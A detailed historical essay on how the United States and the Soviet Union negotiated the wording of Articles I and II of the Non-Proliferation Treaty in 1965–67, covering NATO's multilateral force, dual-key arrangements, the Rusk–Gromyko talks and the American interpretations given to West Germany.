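The Soviet draft also had a wider ban on technical help than the American one, according to the full texts in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's summary volume. The United States proposed to ban assistance in manufacturing nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union proposed to ban passing on any information that would help with their "manufacture or use". Tsarapkin later confirmed that the Soviet draft would prohibit training allies to use nuclear-capable rockets and aircraft.

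Soviet officials made clear that their draft would ban both the MLF and the ANF, though it named neither. Alberque notes that the accompanying explanatory memorandum focused on a NATO multilateral force and did not mention existing arrangements or nuclear consultation. The draft itself was worded much more broadly.

### One ship under both drafts

On an MLF ship owned jointly by several allies, including West Germany, a German officer might serve on the team that would launch the missiles. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2018), a collection of documents, includes a December 1965 New York Times article that describes a possible firing rule. The American president and the leaders of at least two other participating countries would have to order a launch, though the allies had yet to devise the system. This would give the president a veto, but the West German chancellor could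 neither order a launch alone nor prevent one if the president and two other allies agreed to it.

The American draft permits this ship. The chancellor cannot fire the missiles, so they are not under West Germany's national control. The number of states and organisations that can independently use nuclear weapons stays the same, because the force cannot act without the president. The officer learns to operate a missile but not to make a warhead, so nobody has helped West Germany manufacture one.

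The Soviet draft prohibits the force on several grounds. West Germany participates in ownership because it owns part of the force. American lawyers might have answered that the Germans owned a share of the ship and its rockets while the warheads stayed in American custody, but this would have removed only the objection to ownership. The chancellor's vote on firing is participation in control, even if the other leaders can decide without it. The officer participates in use, and his training involves information about use. Sending him home would leave the objections to the vote and to ownership. The American veto makes no difference because nothing in the Soviet draft depends on who can prevent a launch.

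An officer at an air base in West Germany might be assigned to fly a German aircraft that would carry an American bomb under a dual-key arrangement. The American draft permits this. Under the Soviet draft, ownership would not be a problem, because the bomb is wholly American. But the pilot has trained to drop it and would do so in a war, so it is hard to say that he does not participate in its use.

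### The trade Keeny saw

Spurgeon Keeny, a member of the National Security Council staff, told Bundy in a note of 4 October 1965, which Alberque quotes, that he would take the Soviet wording "to prohibit our existing NATO arrangements" unless the two governments clearly agreed otherwise. He had worried about this throughout the argument over the MLF. A treaty on these terms could have required the United States to dismantle the dual-key system that much of NATO's defence relied on.

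Keeny also saw a bargain. The Soviet wording covered both the existing dual-key system and the MLF, a proposed joint fleet. If Moscow cared mainly about the fleet, it might eventually drop the words that threatened the dual-key system, provided Washington gave up the MLF. Each government would then be giving up something it did not have, since the fleet had not been built and the Soviets had little prospect of obtaining a ban on the dual-key system.

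This was a guess about Soviet priorities, but there was some evidence for it. In 1963 Dobrynin had been willing to accept NATO's existing arrangements. When Rusk asked him on 29 October 1965 whether the Soviet draft was aimed at those arrangements, he said it was aimed only at stopping proliferation. His answer settled little, because the two governments disagreed about what counted as proliferation. In the same conversation Dobrynin said the two governments could agree on a treaty quickly if the United States ruled out West German access to control over nuclear weapons.

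### Loop-holes

The General Assembly took up the dispute that autumn. The United States submitted a resolution calling for quick agreement in Geneva, and the Soviet Union submitted one that repeated its ban on participation. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, set both aside in favour of a text by the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee. On 19 November 1965 the Assembly adopted it as Resolution 2028 by 93 votes to 0, with Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania abstaining.

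The resolution set out five principles for the treaty. Both sides invoked the one requiring the treaty to be "void of any loop-holes" through which any power, nuclear or not, could proliferate nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly. Under the others, the treaty had to balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states, be a step towards disarmament, contain workable provisions to make it effective, and respect regional treaties that banned nuclear weapons.

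Washington and Moscow could both vote for the phrase about loop-holes because the resolution did not define proliferation. Moscow considered the MLF the loop-hole, while Washington maintained that a force under an American veto would not be proliferation. Both kept quoting the phrase, though it did little to help either argue against the other.

Meanwhile, newspapers reported that West German aircraft were carrying American nuclear warheads. The White House replied on 22 November, in a statement included in NATO's collection, by repeating the rules on American custody and presidential release. On 8 December Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, that his government rejected the "two-key" system in West Germany and any attempt to "camouflage" West German access behind a NATO committee. Taken literally, this meant he now opposed the two-key system and McNamara's consultation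 plan as well as joint ownership.

That same day in Washington, Rusk cited the resolution to Dobrynin as a reason to agree on a text as soon as possible. He added that if the Soviets were really objecting to NATO, "we could not help them".

Kosygin quoted the phrase in a letter to President Johnson and asked him to clarify NATO's nuclear arrangements. The letter and Johnson's reply are undated, but Alberque places them around 11 and 23 January 1966. Kosygin wrote that West Germany's final goal was obviously to possess nuclear weapons. He warned that if it gained access to them through the MLF, the ANF or some "atomic committee", the Soviet Union would have to take whatever measures its security required.

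Johnson replied that proliferation occurred when a non-nuclear nation acquired a national nuclear capability, or became entitled or able to fire nuclear weapons without the "explicit concurrent decision" of a nation that already had them. He wrote that the definition applied to West Germany and that the United States would not give national control of nuclear weapons to any country. But he refused to sign anything that would deny the allies "the possibility of participating in their own defense" through arrangements that did not amount to proliferation. The Soviet draft prohibited such participation. Under Johnson's definition, the jointly owned ship did not count as proliferation. Alberque thinks the exchange pushed Johnson further towards consultation and away from joint ownership, but the wording of Johnson's letter allowed for both.

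### The March amendments

At about the same time, American officials were writing a similar definition into their draft treaty. The amendments they tabled on 21 March 1966 defined "control" as the "right or ability to fire" nuclear weapons without a "concurrent decision" by an existing nuclear-weapon state.

American and British officials had argued over almost every word of the American draft. The agency first wrote "independent power to use nuclear weapons", but George Ball insisted on changing it. Foster complained from Geneva that "concurrent decision" suggested two decisions, one by the nuclear power and one by its ally, and that the Soviets would notice. The British doubted that "fire" covered dropping a bomb, and preferred "consent" to "concurrent decision". American officials replied that a nuclear power might consent in advance and let its ally choose when to use the weapons, whereas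 a concurrent decision had to be made at the time of use.

The amendments also closed a gap in the counting clause. Under the August draft, Britain could have given its whole arsenal to a group of non-nuclear allies without joining the group, because the number of holders would have stayed at five and no single ally would have had national control. The new text barred transfers to an association of non-nuclear states. Fisher told Tsarapkin that a nuclear power forming a joint force would now have to keep its veto or put all its nuclear weapons into the force. The Americans also replaced "nuclear State" with "nuclear-weapon State" to placate India, which had a large civil nuclear programme.

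West German officials asked whether the definition would affect the release of warheads to allied forces in wartime. Foster told them it would not, because the president's decision to release the warheads would be the concurrent decision the text required. The Americans also assured them that a European force could still decide by majority if a nuclear power such as Britain merged its weapons into it.

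Tsarapkin had seen the amendments in February and found no real difference from the original draft. He objected that an ally could still have access to nuclear weapons, own them and have them at its disposal, and that the treaty would forbid only firing them.

In July 1966 Canada gave the Geneva committee a table setting out the American and Soviet drafts, according to United Nations records. The table below compares the two drafts on the arrangements in dispute.

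| Text | Jointly owned ship with a US veto | Joint force deciding by majority | Dual-key aircraft | Consultation on nuclear planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, August 1965 | Permitted | Banned, unless a nuclear state gave up its whole arsenal to create the force | Permitted | Permitted |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Banned | Banned | Banned on a literal reading | Unclear |
| US amendments, March 1966 | Permitted | Banned, unless a nuclear state joined the force with its whole arsenal | Permitted | Permitted |

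Soviet officials gave conflicting answers about dual-key aircraft and consultation. Kosygin told Chalfont that any change that associated West Germany more closely with nuclear weapons, including through consultation and planning, would rule out a treaty. Early in March O. A. Grinevsky, a member of the Soviet delegation in Geneva, told the Americans that the Soviet draft was not meant to cover existing arrangements, and that the attitude to McNamara's committee would depend on whether it did more than consult. He said Moscow would make speeches against both but would not ultimately insist on banning them. Within days, however, Tsarapkin told Fisher and Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, that NATO would have to alter existing arrangements if they were contrary to the treaty.

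Tsarapkin was senior to Grinevsky, who may only have been testing the American reaction. But Grinevsky's account fitted what Dobrynin had said in 1963 and pointed towards the trade Keeny had suggested.

### Physical access

In the summer of 1966 Soviet diplomats stressed the need to deny non-nuclear states "physical access" to nuclear weapons, a term their own draft did not contain. Rusk tried to use the term in a short text he circulated on 23 June, in which nuclear states would promise not to help others obtain physical access. The Joint Chiefs understood this as a test of whether Moscow sincerely wanted a treaty. *Comments on the Proposed Revision of the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1966), a memorandum by U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, collected the replies. McNamara and several others agreed to the text on the understanding that NATO's existing arrangements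 would not change.

Fisher doubted that the two were compatible. Allied troops transported American nuclear weapons and attached them to their own planes and missiles. The weapons were under American custody, with safeguards that included coded locks, but the troops had physical access to them in the ordinary sense of the words.

Foster had made the difficulty worse on 28 June by telling the Geneva committee that the allies did none of these things. The claim came from a military adviser on his staff. An officer of the Joint Staff had cleared it, reasoning that a weapon not yet keyed to fire was "merely a very expensive chunk of iron filled with uranium". Alexis Johnson thought this definition politically indefensible. After reading the Geneva conversations, he also concluded that the Soviets were aiming the phrase at NATO's present arrangements, a conclusion hard to reconcile with Grinevsky's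 assurance.

Fisher's alternative, set out on 8 July, relied on American law. The US government had argued that the dual key complied with the Atomic Energy Act because no transfer took place while Americans kept custody. On this reading, a transfer could occur only when the president decided to use the weapons in a war or when one was imminent, and his powers as commander-in-chief would then override the Act. A treaty that banned transfer in the same sense would not prohibit the dual key and would not have to mention it.

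He also thought the word "national" was no longer needed. The limitation no longer seemed relevant to the arrangements Washington had in mind, and Rusk and McNamara had both told Congress that the United States would not give up control of its weapons. Without that word, the United States could promise not to transfer control to any non-nuclear state or any group of states. The European option would then be limited to a federal state that inherited its members' nuclear weapons.

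Few in Washington now objected. The Joint Chiefs saw no current military need for new sharing arrangements, and according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's summary, nobody in the discussion of Rusk's draft thought it essential to protect the MLF or the ANF. On 11 July Alexis Johnson recommended a ban on transferring "nuclear weapons or control over them" to any non-nuclear-weapon state or group of states, wording close to that of the final treaty. He believed the ban would preserve every option except, possibly, the unlikely one of Britain giving up its whole arsenal before a united Europe existed to inherit it. By his reading, the ban would still have allowed a jointly owned ship under an American veto.

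## How was the wording agreed in the autumn of 1966?

The Geneva disarmament session closed on 25 August 1966 without a treaty, but it had brought the two sides closer. Fisher had given Alexei Roshchin, Tsarapkin's successor as the Soviet delegate, a simplified draft built around a ban on transfer, as a personal suggestion. Roshchin thought it did too little about transfers through military alliances. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Fisher still concluded that agreement might be possible. He wanted someone at the highest level to tell Moscow that Washington was not considering any joint ownership of nuclear weapons, and that it would not give up NATO's existing arrangements or the allies' right to consultation.

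### Foster's memorandum and Johnson's question

Alberque summarises a memorandum that Foster sent Rusk on 30 August, setting out the order of moves. Johnson should first tell Erhard, who was due in Washington in late September, that the hardware solution was dead. Europeans could have a nuclear force only through "a true political federation involving one of the existing nuclear powers". Once Bonn had accepted this, Washington should also tell the Soviet Union. If Moscow then agreed to negotiate on the basis of NATO's present arrangements and "the legitimate right to consultation within an Alliance", that would show it was serious about a treaty.

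Johnson gave Rusk a narrower question to ask Gromyko. Would the Soviet Union sign if the United States promised never to give up its veto over firing, "whatever the form of nuclear organization in the West"? A joint fleet under an American veto would have met that condition, so Johnson was offering Moscow less than Foster had suggested.

According to the agency's history, in September 1966 the United States was ready to sign a treaty that prohibited the MLF, and the Soviet Union was ready to accept one that left NATO's existing arrangements alone, provided the text did not explicitly renounce the MLF or endorse those arrangements.

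### Two records of the same talks

Rusk and Gromyko were both in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and their officials kept separate records. The Soviet account, *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), is a secret brief dated 28 October that covers conversations between 20 September and 3 October. In places it switches to the first person, and someone has written Gromyko's name by hand beside one such passage. The Russian foreign ministry published the brief in 2020, in a volume marking fifty years since the treaty took effect. Russia had been accusing NATO of violating the treaty for several years, so the ministry had a reason to choose papers that showed Gromyko demanding tight limits. The officials who wrote the brief also had a reason to show their minister pressing hard and the Americans giving ground. For both reasons, the passages in which Gromyko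 concedes something deserve the most trust.

Both ministers said they were in a hurry. India wanted to keep the right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, and other countries were asking for nuclear disarmament or security guarantees before they would sign. Rusk said that some countries were already "seven months pregnant" with a bomb. Gromyko replied that India's foreign minister had raised such conditions only timidly a year earlier and was now much firmer.

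At the Waldorf Towers on 22 September, Gromyko asked whether Washington would accept a ban on transferring nuclear weapons to non-nuclear states "directly or indirectly". By "indirectly" he meant through an alliance. Rusk's answer, in the State Department's record, was "an unqualified yes". He added that only the president could order the firing of American weapons, in an alliance or outside one. Gromyko said this was not the question. Moscow regarded the MLF, the ANF and ships with mixed crews as access to nuclear weapons, whoever gave the order to fire, and he wanted to know whether the plans still existed. If they did not, and Washington accepted a ban on direct and indirect proliferation, Gromyko said, the Soviet Union "would be fully satisfied".

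Rusk did not answer directly. He said he could no more give Moscow a veto at the NATO table than Moscow could give Washington one in the Warsaw Pact, and he complained that "a great deal of theology" had grown up around certain terms. The Soviet brief records two further remarks. When Gromyko asked about the joint force, Rusk interjected that he did not know himself whether the plans existed. He also said, after asking that it stay out of the official record, that the United States and NATO had their own reasons for never letting West Germany fire nuclear weapons. The American record leaves out both remarks, but the second fits what Rusk told Gromyko two days later about wartime memories in France, Belgium and the Netherlands.

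The ministers left Foster and Roshchin to look for wording before their next meeting. On 23 September the Soviet delegation gave the General Assembly a declaration accusing the Western powers of leaving loop-holes for West Germany. Alberque writes that the Americans felt betrayed and that Rusk reacted sharply the next evening. But neither record of that evening shows him mentioning the declaration, and he spent much of the evening arguing that the two sides had almost agreed.

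### "Through" an alliance or "to" an alliance

By the time Rusk arrived for dinner at the Soviet Mission on 24 September, the negotiators had three versions of Article I. The State Department's interpreter recorded Foster's description of them. The first, to which both sides had contributed, banned transfers to non-nuclear states "through military alliances or groups of states". The negotiators had removed "access" because the word raised difficulties, and "right to fire" because Washington would have needed to add an exception for the president's orders. The Americans had accepted a Soviet suggestion to add "control over". The second version, which the Soviet negotiators had produced that afternoon, banned transfers *to* alliances and groups of states. The third banned transfers "to any recipient whatsoever".

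The change from "through" to "to" covered most of what remained in dispute. If the United States gave ten warheads to NATO and NATO passed them on to the West German air force, the first version would prohibit the transaction, because West Germany would receive the warheads through the alliance. If NATO instead kept the warheads in its own fleet, with German officers among the crews, no non-nuclear state would have received one, so a ban on transfers "through" alliances might not apply.

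Gromyko objected to this second case. According to *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that the treaty had to stop alliances from serving as "transfer channels" and also ban transfers to the alliances themselves, "into their collective ownership or control", because non-nuclear members would otherwise gain access from inside. He once used three teacups to make the argument. They may have stood for a nuclear state, an alliance and a non-nuclear member, though this is not in the American record. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's detailed history, Soviet diplomats had already asked in May 1963 for a ban on "group international control" as well as national control.

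The Americans had few objections to the substance. Foster said that the Soviet wording fully accorded with American law, which Washington had no intention of changing, but that it would be politically unwise at that moment. According to the Soviet brief, he said more bluntly that an open ban on the MLF and the ANF would "rub salt in the wound" in relations with the allies. Goldberg, the UN ambassador, reportedly said that the Soviet arguments appealed to him. Rusk held back, and the Soviet officials guessed that this was because of Erhard's coming visit.

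Foster then looked for a way to ban the transfer without naming the alliance. According to the Soviet brief, he proposed that nuclear weapons should not go to anyone "whomsoever", and explained that the word could cover alliances as well as individual countries. In the American record, he defends the third version, "to any recipient whatsoever", for the same reason. These are probably the same phrase, which Soviet officials translated into Russian in 1966 and a translator put back into English decades later. The final treaty also uses "to any recipient whatsoever".

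Gromyko did not accept it that evening. He complained that all the American versions treated alliances as "mere transmitters" of weapons. He also thought that "any recipient whatsoever" seemed to prohibit a state from transferring weapons to itself, and so was open to at least two interpretations. This ambiguity mattered because the difficulty with any joint force was the relation between a nuclear state and an alliance it belonged to. Above all, he wanted the treaty itself to ban transfers to alliances. He would not settle for an agreed interpretation, even one with the same meaning, because after signing the ministers would go home and each government would read the text in its own interest.

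### Rusk's ninety-nine per cent

Rusk tried to make the disagreement look small by saying that the two sides agreed on 99 per cent of the problem, which he reduced to three propositions: the United States would not transfer nuclear weapons to any non-nuclear country, directly or indirectly; it would not help such a country become a nuclear power; and it would never delegate to anyone else the right to fire American weapons. In one place the American record has "did not have agreement on 99%", but "not" must be a slip for "now", since Rusk ends the same argument by saying that the two sides did agree.

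Rusk said the remaining 1 per cent was a controversy over the concepts of ownership, control and access. On ownership, he said Moscow might object if a NATO ally paid towards the upkeep of American nuclear weapons on its territory, but this had nothing to do with proliferation. On control, he said Washington could not tell allies who were targets of Soviet weapons that they would have no voice in a decision to go to war. According to the Soviet brief, Gromyko replied that the remark about allied payments caused only "bewilderment".

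Moscow had objected to a jointly owned fleet on grounds of ownership, control and access, so Rusk's 1 per cent contained most of the dispute about the MLF. The figure was misleading about how close the governments were on that issue, but it was quite a good guide to the eventual text. The finished articles ban the transfer of weapons, help with making them and the transfer of control, which is close to Rusk's three propositions.

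### What the treaty would leave out

Rusk also asked what Moscow thought about consultation within alliances. Gromyko's answer, which appears in both accounts, is the most important Soviet concession on record from these talks. In the American account, he said he was not raising consultation, since the treaty should state what it prohibits and not what it allows. The Soviet brief also records that he would not raise the issue of consultations "in and of themselves". Only the American account includes his caveat that he could draw certain conclusions from what Rusk had said about West Germany taking part in a decision to go to war.

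Gromyko conceded less than some later accounts suggest. Alberque takes his words to mean that the treaty would cover only warheads, not delivery systems. Gromyko did say that the ministers were discussing nuclear weapons "as such", but he does not exclude delivery systems from the treaty in either record. Rusk raised the subject, remarking that Moscow's allies had received vehicles able to carry nuclear weapons while Moscow presumably kept the decision to use them. Gromyko asked whether that was a question, then said that his government was taking no steps towards proliferation.

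He also avoided approving any particular arrangement. When Rusk asked whether the three Polaris submarines that the United States had assigned to NATO would violate the treaty, Gromyko said he did not know. He thought that it depended on whether they were an American force or part of a joint one, and that it was too early to discuss existing arrangements.

The records differ most on war. In the American account, Rusk said the ministers were discussing peacetime conditions and that if war came "all bets were off". He later listed three matters they had "usefully excluded": the situation once a war had begun, the decision to go to war, and political relations among allies. Alberque concludes that both sides agreed the treaty would not deal with control of nuclear weapons in a general war. The American record supports a weaker conclusion, because Gromyko replied to the first remark that these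 were political considerations and did not comment on the later list. The Soviet brief mentions only the third exclusion and omits the remark that all bets were off. Washington had good reason to think that Gromyko had heard its view and chosen not to contest it, but he does not seem to have endorsed it.

### The working group

From 27 September a small group met in New York to turn this into text. Foster, Samuel De Palma and George Bunn, the arms control agency's general counsel, represented the United States, and Roshchin, Roland Timerbaev and Vladimir Shustov represented the Soviet Union. Alberque describes almost continuous sessions, with the most argument over the meaning of "transfer". The group sent a draft to both governments on 30 September.

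The Soviet negotiators gave up four elements of their earlier position:

- They dropped the ban on *participation* in nuclear arrangements, which might have outlawed joint planning and the dual-key system.
- They dropped the ban on *access*, which could have covered allied troops who moved American weapons or attached them to aircraft.
- They dropped the ban on passing on *information* about the use of nuclear weapons, which would have stopped the training of allied crews.
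- They dropped the ban on handing over control of *emplacement*, which threatened the deployment of American weapons on allied territory.

The American negotiators gave up the wording that would have allowed a joint force. They dropped the phrase "national control", the counting clause, and the March definition of control, under which an American veto was enough to satisfy the treaty. Alberque reports that the Americans agreed the treaty would prohibit anything resembling the MLF or the ANF.

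This was close to the trade that Keeny had foreseen a year before. Bunn later said that the Americans got the removal of language that "threatened to embarrass" NATO consultations and two-key arrangements, and the Soviets got a ban on transfers through a group of states. The collection published by NATO includes an annex by Fisher, dated 30 September and titled "Soviet adjustments in working group draft to meet US objections". This list of Soviet concessions, which Fisher attached to a memorandum for the White House aide Bill Moyers, was presumably meant to reassure Washington, and it may make the bargain look more favourable than it was.

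On 28 September Roshchin told Foster that they had reached a common understanding on the main article, although the Soviet side "had not gotten all it wanted". The same day, Foster provisionally accepted wording that met much of Gromyko's demand. It would have banned transfer to non-nuclear states "either individually or collectively" with other members of an alliance or group of states. Washington overruled him. The State Department thought a "public funeral" for the MLF was too much to concede, and Johnson agreed.

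### Camp David and the October meetings

The administration discussed the working group's draft at Camp David on 1 October and could not decide whether it protected everything the United States needed. The arms control agency does not date Washington's rejection of Foster's wording, but the Soviet brief of 3 October places the difficulty at around the same time. It described the ban on collective control as still the main subject of discussion and reported that Foster had gone to Washington to consult.

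Other signs also encouraged the Soviet side. On 2 October Rusk told Gromyko that the United States would co-sponsor a Soviet resolution asking states to do nothing that might hinder a treaty. Gromyko took this to mean that the Americans were ready to abandon their plans for a multilateral force. The next day Goldberg told him that Johnson would never recommend changing the law under which only the president could decide to use nuclear weapons. According to the Soviet account, Goldberg also said that there were "too many cooks" in Washington and that he himself supported the Soviet interpretation of the treaty's purpose. But he had admitted in the same conversation that he was no expert on the subject, and he may have been trying to be agreeable before Gromyko met the president.

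Gromyko went to Washington on 10 October. That morning Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, sent President Johnson a briefing on non-proliferation, according to a note to the State Department's *Memorandum for President Johnson*. It was by Rostow's deputy, Francis Bator, who had argued earlier in the year for consultation in place of joint ownership. According to Alberque, Rusk had to make sure in his talks with Gromyko that Moscow did not object to nuclear planning and consultation in NATO. Gromyko confirmed that the draft should not ban consultation, but kept the right to raise the subject separately. Rusk assured him that West Germany would never be able to fire a nuclear weapon without American consent. Gromyko accepted that the United States government intended this, but reserved judgement about the intentions of "others". The two men told their negotiators to finish the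 text. Gromyko then told reporters that both countries seemed to be "striving to reach agreement", as the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Gromyko, Johnson Talk On A-Spread* (1966).

### The five assurances

On 15 October Rusk gave Johnson the draft of Article I for approval, with five assurances about what it would not affect. Alberque takes them from a memorandum that John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, sent to McNamara that day. The table lists each assurance beside what Soviet officials had said on the same point.

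| Assurance to Johnson | Soviet statements on the point |
|---|---|
| The text would not disturb existing arrangements. | Gromyko declined to discuss them on 24 September. His negotiators then dropped the words that threatened them. |
| It would not affect NATO's decision to go to war or the creation of a NATO nuclear planning committee. | Gromyko would not seek a ban on consultation, but reserved the right to return to it. |
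| It would not prevent the United States from assigning more Polaris or other weapons to NATO. | Asked about the three submarines already assigned, Gromyko said he did not know. |
| It would not rule out a multilateral body to which non-nuclear states contributed, so long as the body did not own the warheads. | Gromyko regarded the MLF and the ANF as access to nuclear weapons. |
| It would not bar a federated European state from succeeding to the nuclear status of one of its members. | Soviet diplomats had objected to nuclear status for such a state in June. The September records do not mention it. |

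Only the second assurance was based on something Gromyko had clearly said, while the first relied on what his negotiators had removed from the draft. The others were American interpretations of the text. Moscow had opposed earlier forms of the fourth and fifth, and had not responded to the rest.

The fourth went furthest. The MLF that Herter offered in 1960 would have kept its warheads in American custody, so a new force might have met the condition if the allies owned only the ships and missiles. That seems to conflict with the working group's understanding that the treaty would prohibit anything like the MLF. The conflict disappears if the MLF means a force that holds nuclear warheads, but Gromyko had objected to German crews as well as to ownership. Johnson approved the text, although he reportedly told his officials that there was "not one chance in a hundred that the Soviets will buy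 it". Since Soviet negotiators had helped to write the draft, he may have been thinking of the assurances as much as the wording.

### From October to December

On 19 October, Harlan Cleveland, the American ambassador to NATO, told the allies that Gromyko had called nuclear arrangements within an alliance a question "for allies themselves to decide, without outside interference". Neither record of the September meetings contains a statement that generous. Gromyko may have said it on 10 October, or Cleveland may have overstated a more cautious remark to reassure worried allies.

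On 4 November the General Assembly adopted the Soviet resolution, which the United States also sponsored, by 110 votes to 1. Foster and Dobrynin resumed work on the text five days later. According to the arms control agency, the two sides reached tentative agreement on the basic provisions only in December. Rusk then showed the wording to several allied foreign ministers around the time of their meeting in Paris, where NATO announced the Nuclear Planning Group. The provisions on inspection took another year to settle.

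The allies had known about the talks, but according to the agency's own history, Washington had not consulted them on the wording. When Rusk told Gromyko in September that he would have to consult the allies before finally agreeing, the Soviet officials inferred that he expected no serious trouble. If so, he was wrong, because the news provoked a sharp reaction, above all in West Germany, where the new chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly attacked Foster by name.

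### Article I, phrase by phrase

The agency's history presents the two articles as agreed in December 1966 but takes their wording from a 1968 collection, so some details may have changed in between. Article I opens with a promise by "each nuclear-weapon State Party to the Treaty". The finished treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which limits the group to the five existing nuclear powers.

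Each nuclear-weapon state undertakes "not to transfer" nuclear weapons. The treaty does not define "transfer", although the working group had argued about the word more than anything else. Washington could therefore keep Fisher's reading from July, under which no transfer takes place as long as Americans hold custody of the warhead in peacetime.

Foster's solution was the phrase "to any recipient whatsoever", which covers a non-nuclear state, an alliance, a jointly owned fleet and, read literally, another nuclear power. The ban therefore applies to the second case above, in which NATO keeps the ten warheads for itself. Gromyko got the prohibition he wanted on transfers to alliances, but without the word "alliance", and he had to rely on the kind of shared interpretation he had rejected in September.

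A nuclear state may not transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The words "or other nuclear explosive devices" deal with India's demand. In August Fisher had told the Geneva committee that a device for peaceful explosions, such as digging a canal, could not be distinguished from a weapon. Washington and Moscow had no real disagreement about this.

The ban extends to "control over such weapons or explosive devices". These words prohibit a nuclear state from handing over the power to use a weapon even if the weapon stays where it is, for example by letting a committee of allies decide by majority vote when to fire it. Unlike the earlier drafts, the final text neither explicitly allows nor bans a committee in which the United States keeps a veto.

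Both sides had accepted the phrase "directly, or indirectly" since the first Soviet-American exchanges, though they had meant different things by it. Because the wording does not limit who the recipient is, the phrase mainly stops a nuclear state from evading the ban through an intermediary.

The second half of the article forbids a nuclear state "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear state to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to acquire control over them. This ban covers only help to non-nuclear states, so although the United States may not give Britain a finished warhead, Article I does not stop it from helping Britain design or build one.

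### Article II, and who may manufacture

In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise in turn not to receive weapons, devices or control over them "from any transferor whatsoever". That phrase covers suppliers outside the treaty, as China and France seemed likely to be, so West Germany could not accept a weapon from France even if France had never promised to withhold it.

Non-nuclear states also promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. Article I does not limit how many weapons the nuclear powers can make. A ban on transfers alone would have left West Germany free to build its own bomb, while a ban on manufacture by all states would have been a disarmament treaty, which neither Washington nor Moscow was offering. India and other non-aligned states resented the inequality and wanted the nuclear powers to stop producing material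 for bombs in return.

Finally, non-nuclear states agree not to "seek or receive any assistance in the manufacture" of nuclear weapons. The two articles do not forbid one non-nuclear state from helping another to build a bomb, because the ban on giving assistance in Article I applies only to the nuclear powers. If the recipient has signed the treaty, it breaks Article II by accepting the help, but if it has not signed, neither article applies.

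## What does the treaty let allies do, and who disputes it?

Articles I and II do not define "transfer" or "control", and before signing, West Germany wanted to know what it would be giving up. In January 1967 its ambassador in Washington, Heinrich Knappstein, asked Foster twelve detailed questions. According to Alberque, Foster answered that the treaty would allow nuclear consultation in NATO, the basing and modernisation of American weapons in Europe, and allied ownership of delivery vehicles. Allies could also train on the vehicles if the vehicles carried no real warheads. He advised discretion, because Moscow would not like some of these interpretations and publicity might endanger the treaty.

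In a note of 3 February, quoted by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Bonn asked for interpretations as binding as the treaty's own obligations, perhaps through an exchange of notes. American officials had said they would probably put the interpretations into the Senate's minutes, but the West Germans doubted that this would be enough in international law. They also wanted Washington to inform Moscow of them officially, so that the Soviets could not later claim to have understood the treaty differently, though they did not think Soviet consent was necessary.

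Rusk had the same worry, and told his colleagues on 26 February that they could hardly "pretend there was a treaty" if the two governments publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point. American officials therefore set out to "achieve Soviet silence, or non-contradiction", a phrase Alberque quotes. They reduced the twelve questions to four and discussed the answers with the NATO allies in early April. On 28 April Foster gave the answers to Roshchin, his Soviet co-chairman in Geneva.

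On 11 May, on Rusk's instructions, Foster read Roshchin a statement about the status of the answers. He said they were neither a formal instrument nor a secret understanding, and that Washington did not need a Soviet comment on them. He added that they were basic to Washington's attitude to the treaty, and that if the Soviet Union officially opposed them at this late stage, "very serious problems would arise". Roshchin said that he understood.

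The administration then kept the answers out of public debate for more than a year. In April 1968, Nicholas Katzenbach, Rusk's deputy, advised Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford that public discussion before the treaty reached the Senate would not serve American or allied interests. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July, and the questions and answers entered the Senate record on 9 July. Hood (2026) notes in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* that 56 states had signed by then.

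### The four answers

The answer on delivery vehicles limits "nuclear weapons" to bombs and warheads, so the United States may give an ally aircraft or missiles to carry them, and control over those vehicles, as long as it does not transfer any bombs or warheads too. Rusk had already told the Italian ambassador in January that a European defence force could own nuclear delivery vehicles, but not warheads, before Europe became a federation.

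According to the answer on consultation, the treaty does not deal with allied planning for nuclear defence, as long as the planning does not result in a transfer of weapons or control. Washington could therefore discuss targets and strategy with its allies, but could not set up a committee with the power to launch a weapon without American consent. The answer covers the Nuclear Planning Group, to which every NATO member except France now belongs.

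The United States argued that it could station nuclear weapons in allied countries because they stayed in American custody. It said that deployment handed over neither the warheads nor the power to use them before a decision to go to war, and that after such a decision the treaty would "no longer be controlling". Washington thus conceded that a transfer might take place in wartime. It therefore needed the treaty to lapse before it handed bombs to allied pilots, or the dual-key arrangement would break Article I at the moment of use.

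The last answer, on the European option, was that a federated state could inherit a member's nuclear status only if it controlled all its external security, including defence and the related parts of foreign policy. It would not need to take over every function of government. The treaty would bar a transfer of weapons, including ownership of them, to anything less than such a state. The answer lists "a multilateral entity" among the barred recipients, which rules out an MLF that owned its warheads.

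The Italians thought this asked for too much unity too soon. They argued that Europe could not reach full federation if the existing nuclear powers kept sole control of the weapons until then. But Chalfont said that Britain would not sign a treaty that allowed a European nuclear force without a federated state. Foster defended the American position by comparing a united Europe and its members to the United States and the original thirteen states. Timerbaev replied that the nuclear member's parliament would have to authorise a transfer to the new state. On Foster's theory, the new state would inherit the weapons along with everything else the old state had, so no transfer would occur.

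No such federation exists, but Moscow resisted this answer more than the other three. Grinevsky told the Americans in February 1967 that they could hold their own opinion on the European option, but that the Soviet Union would have to reject that opinion if they stated it publicly. In March Gromyko told the American ambassador in Moscow that his government would not be bound by any interpretation of it.

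### Does the treaty lapse in war?

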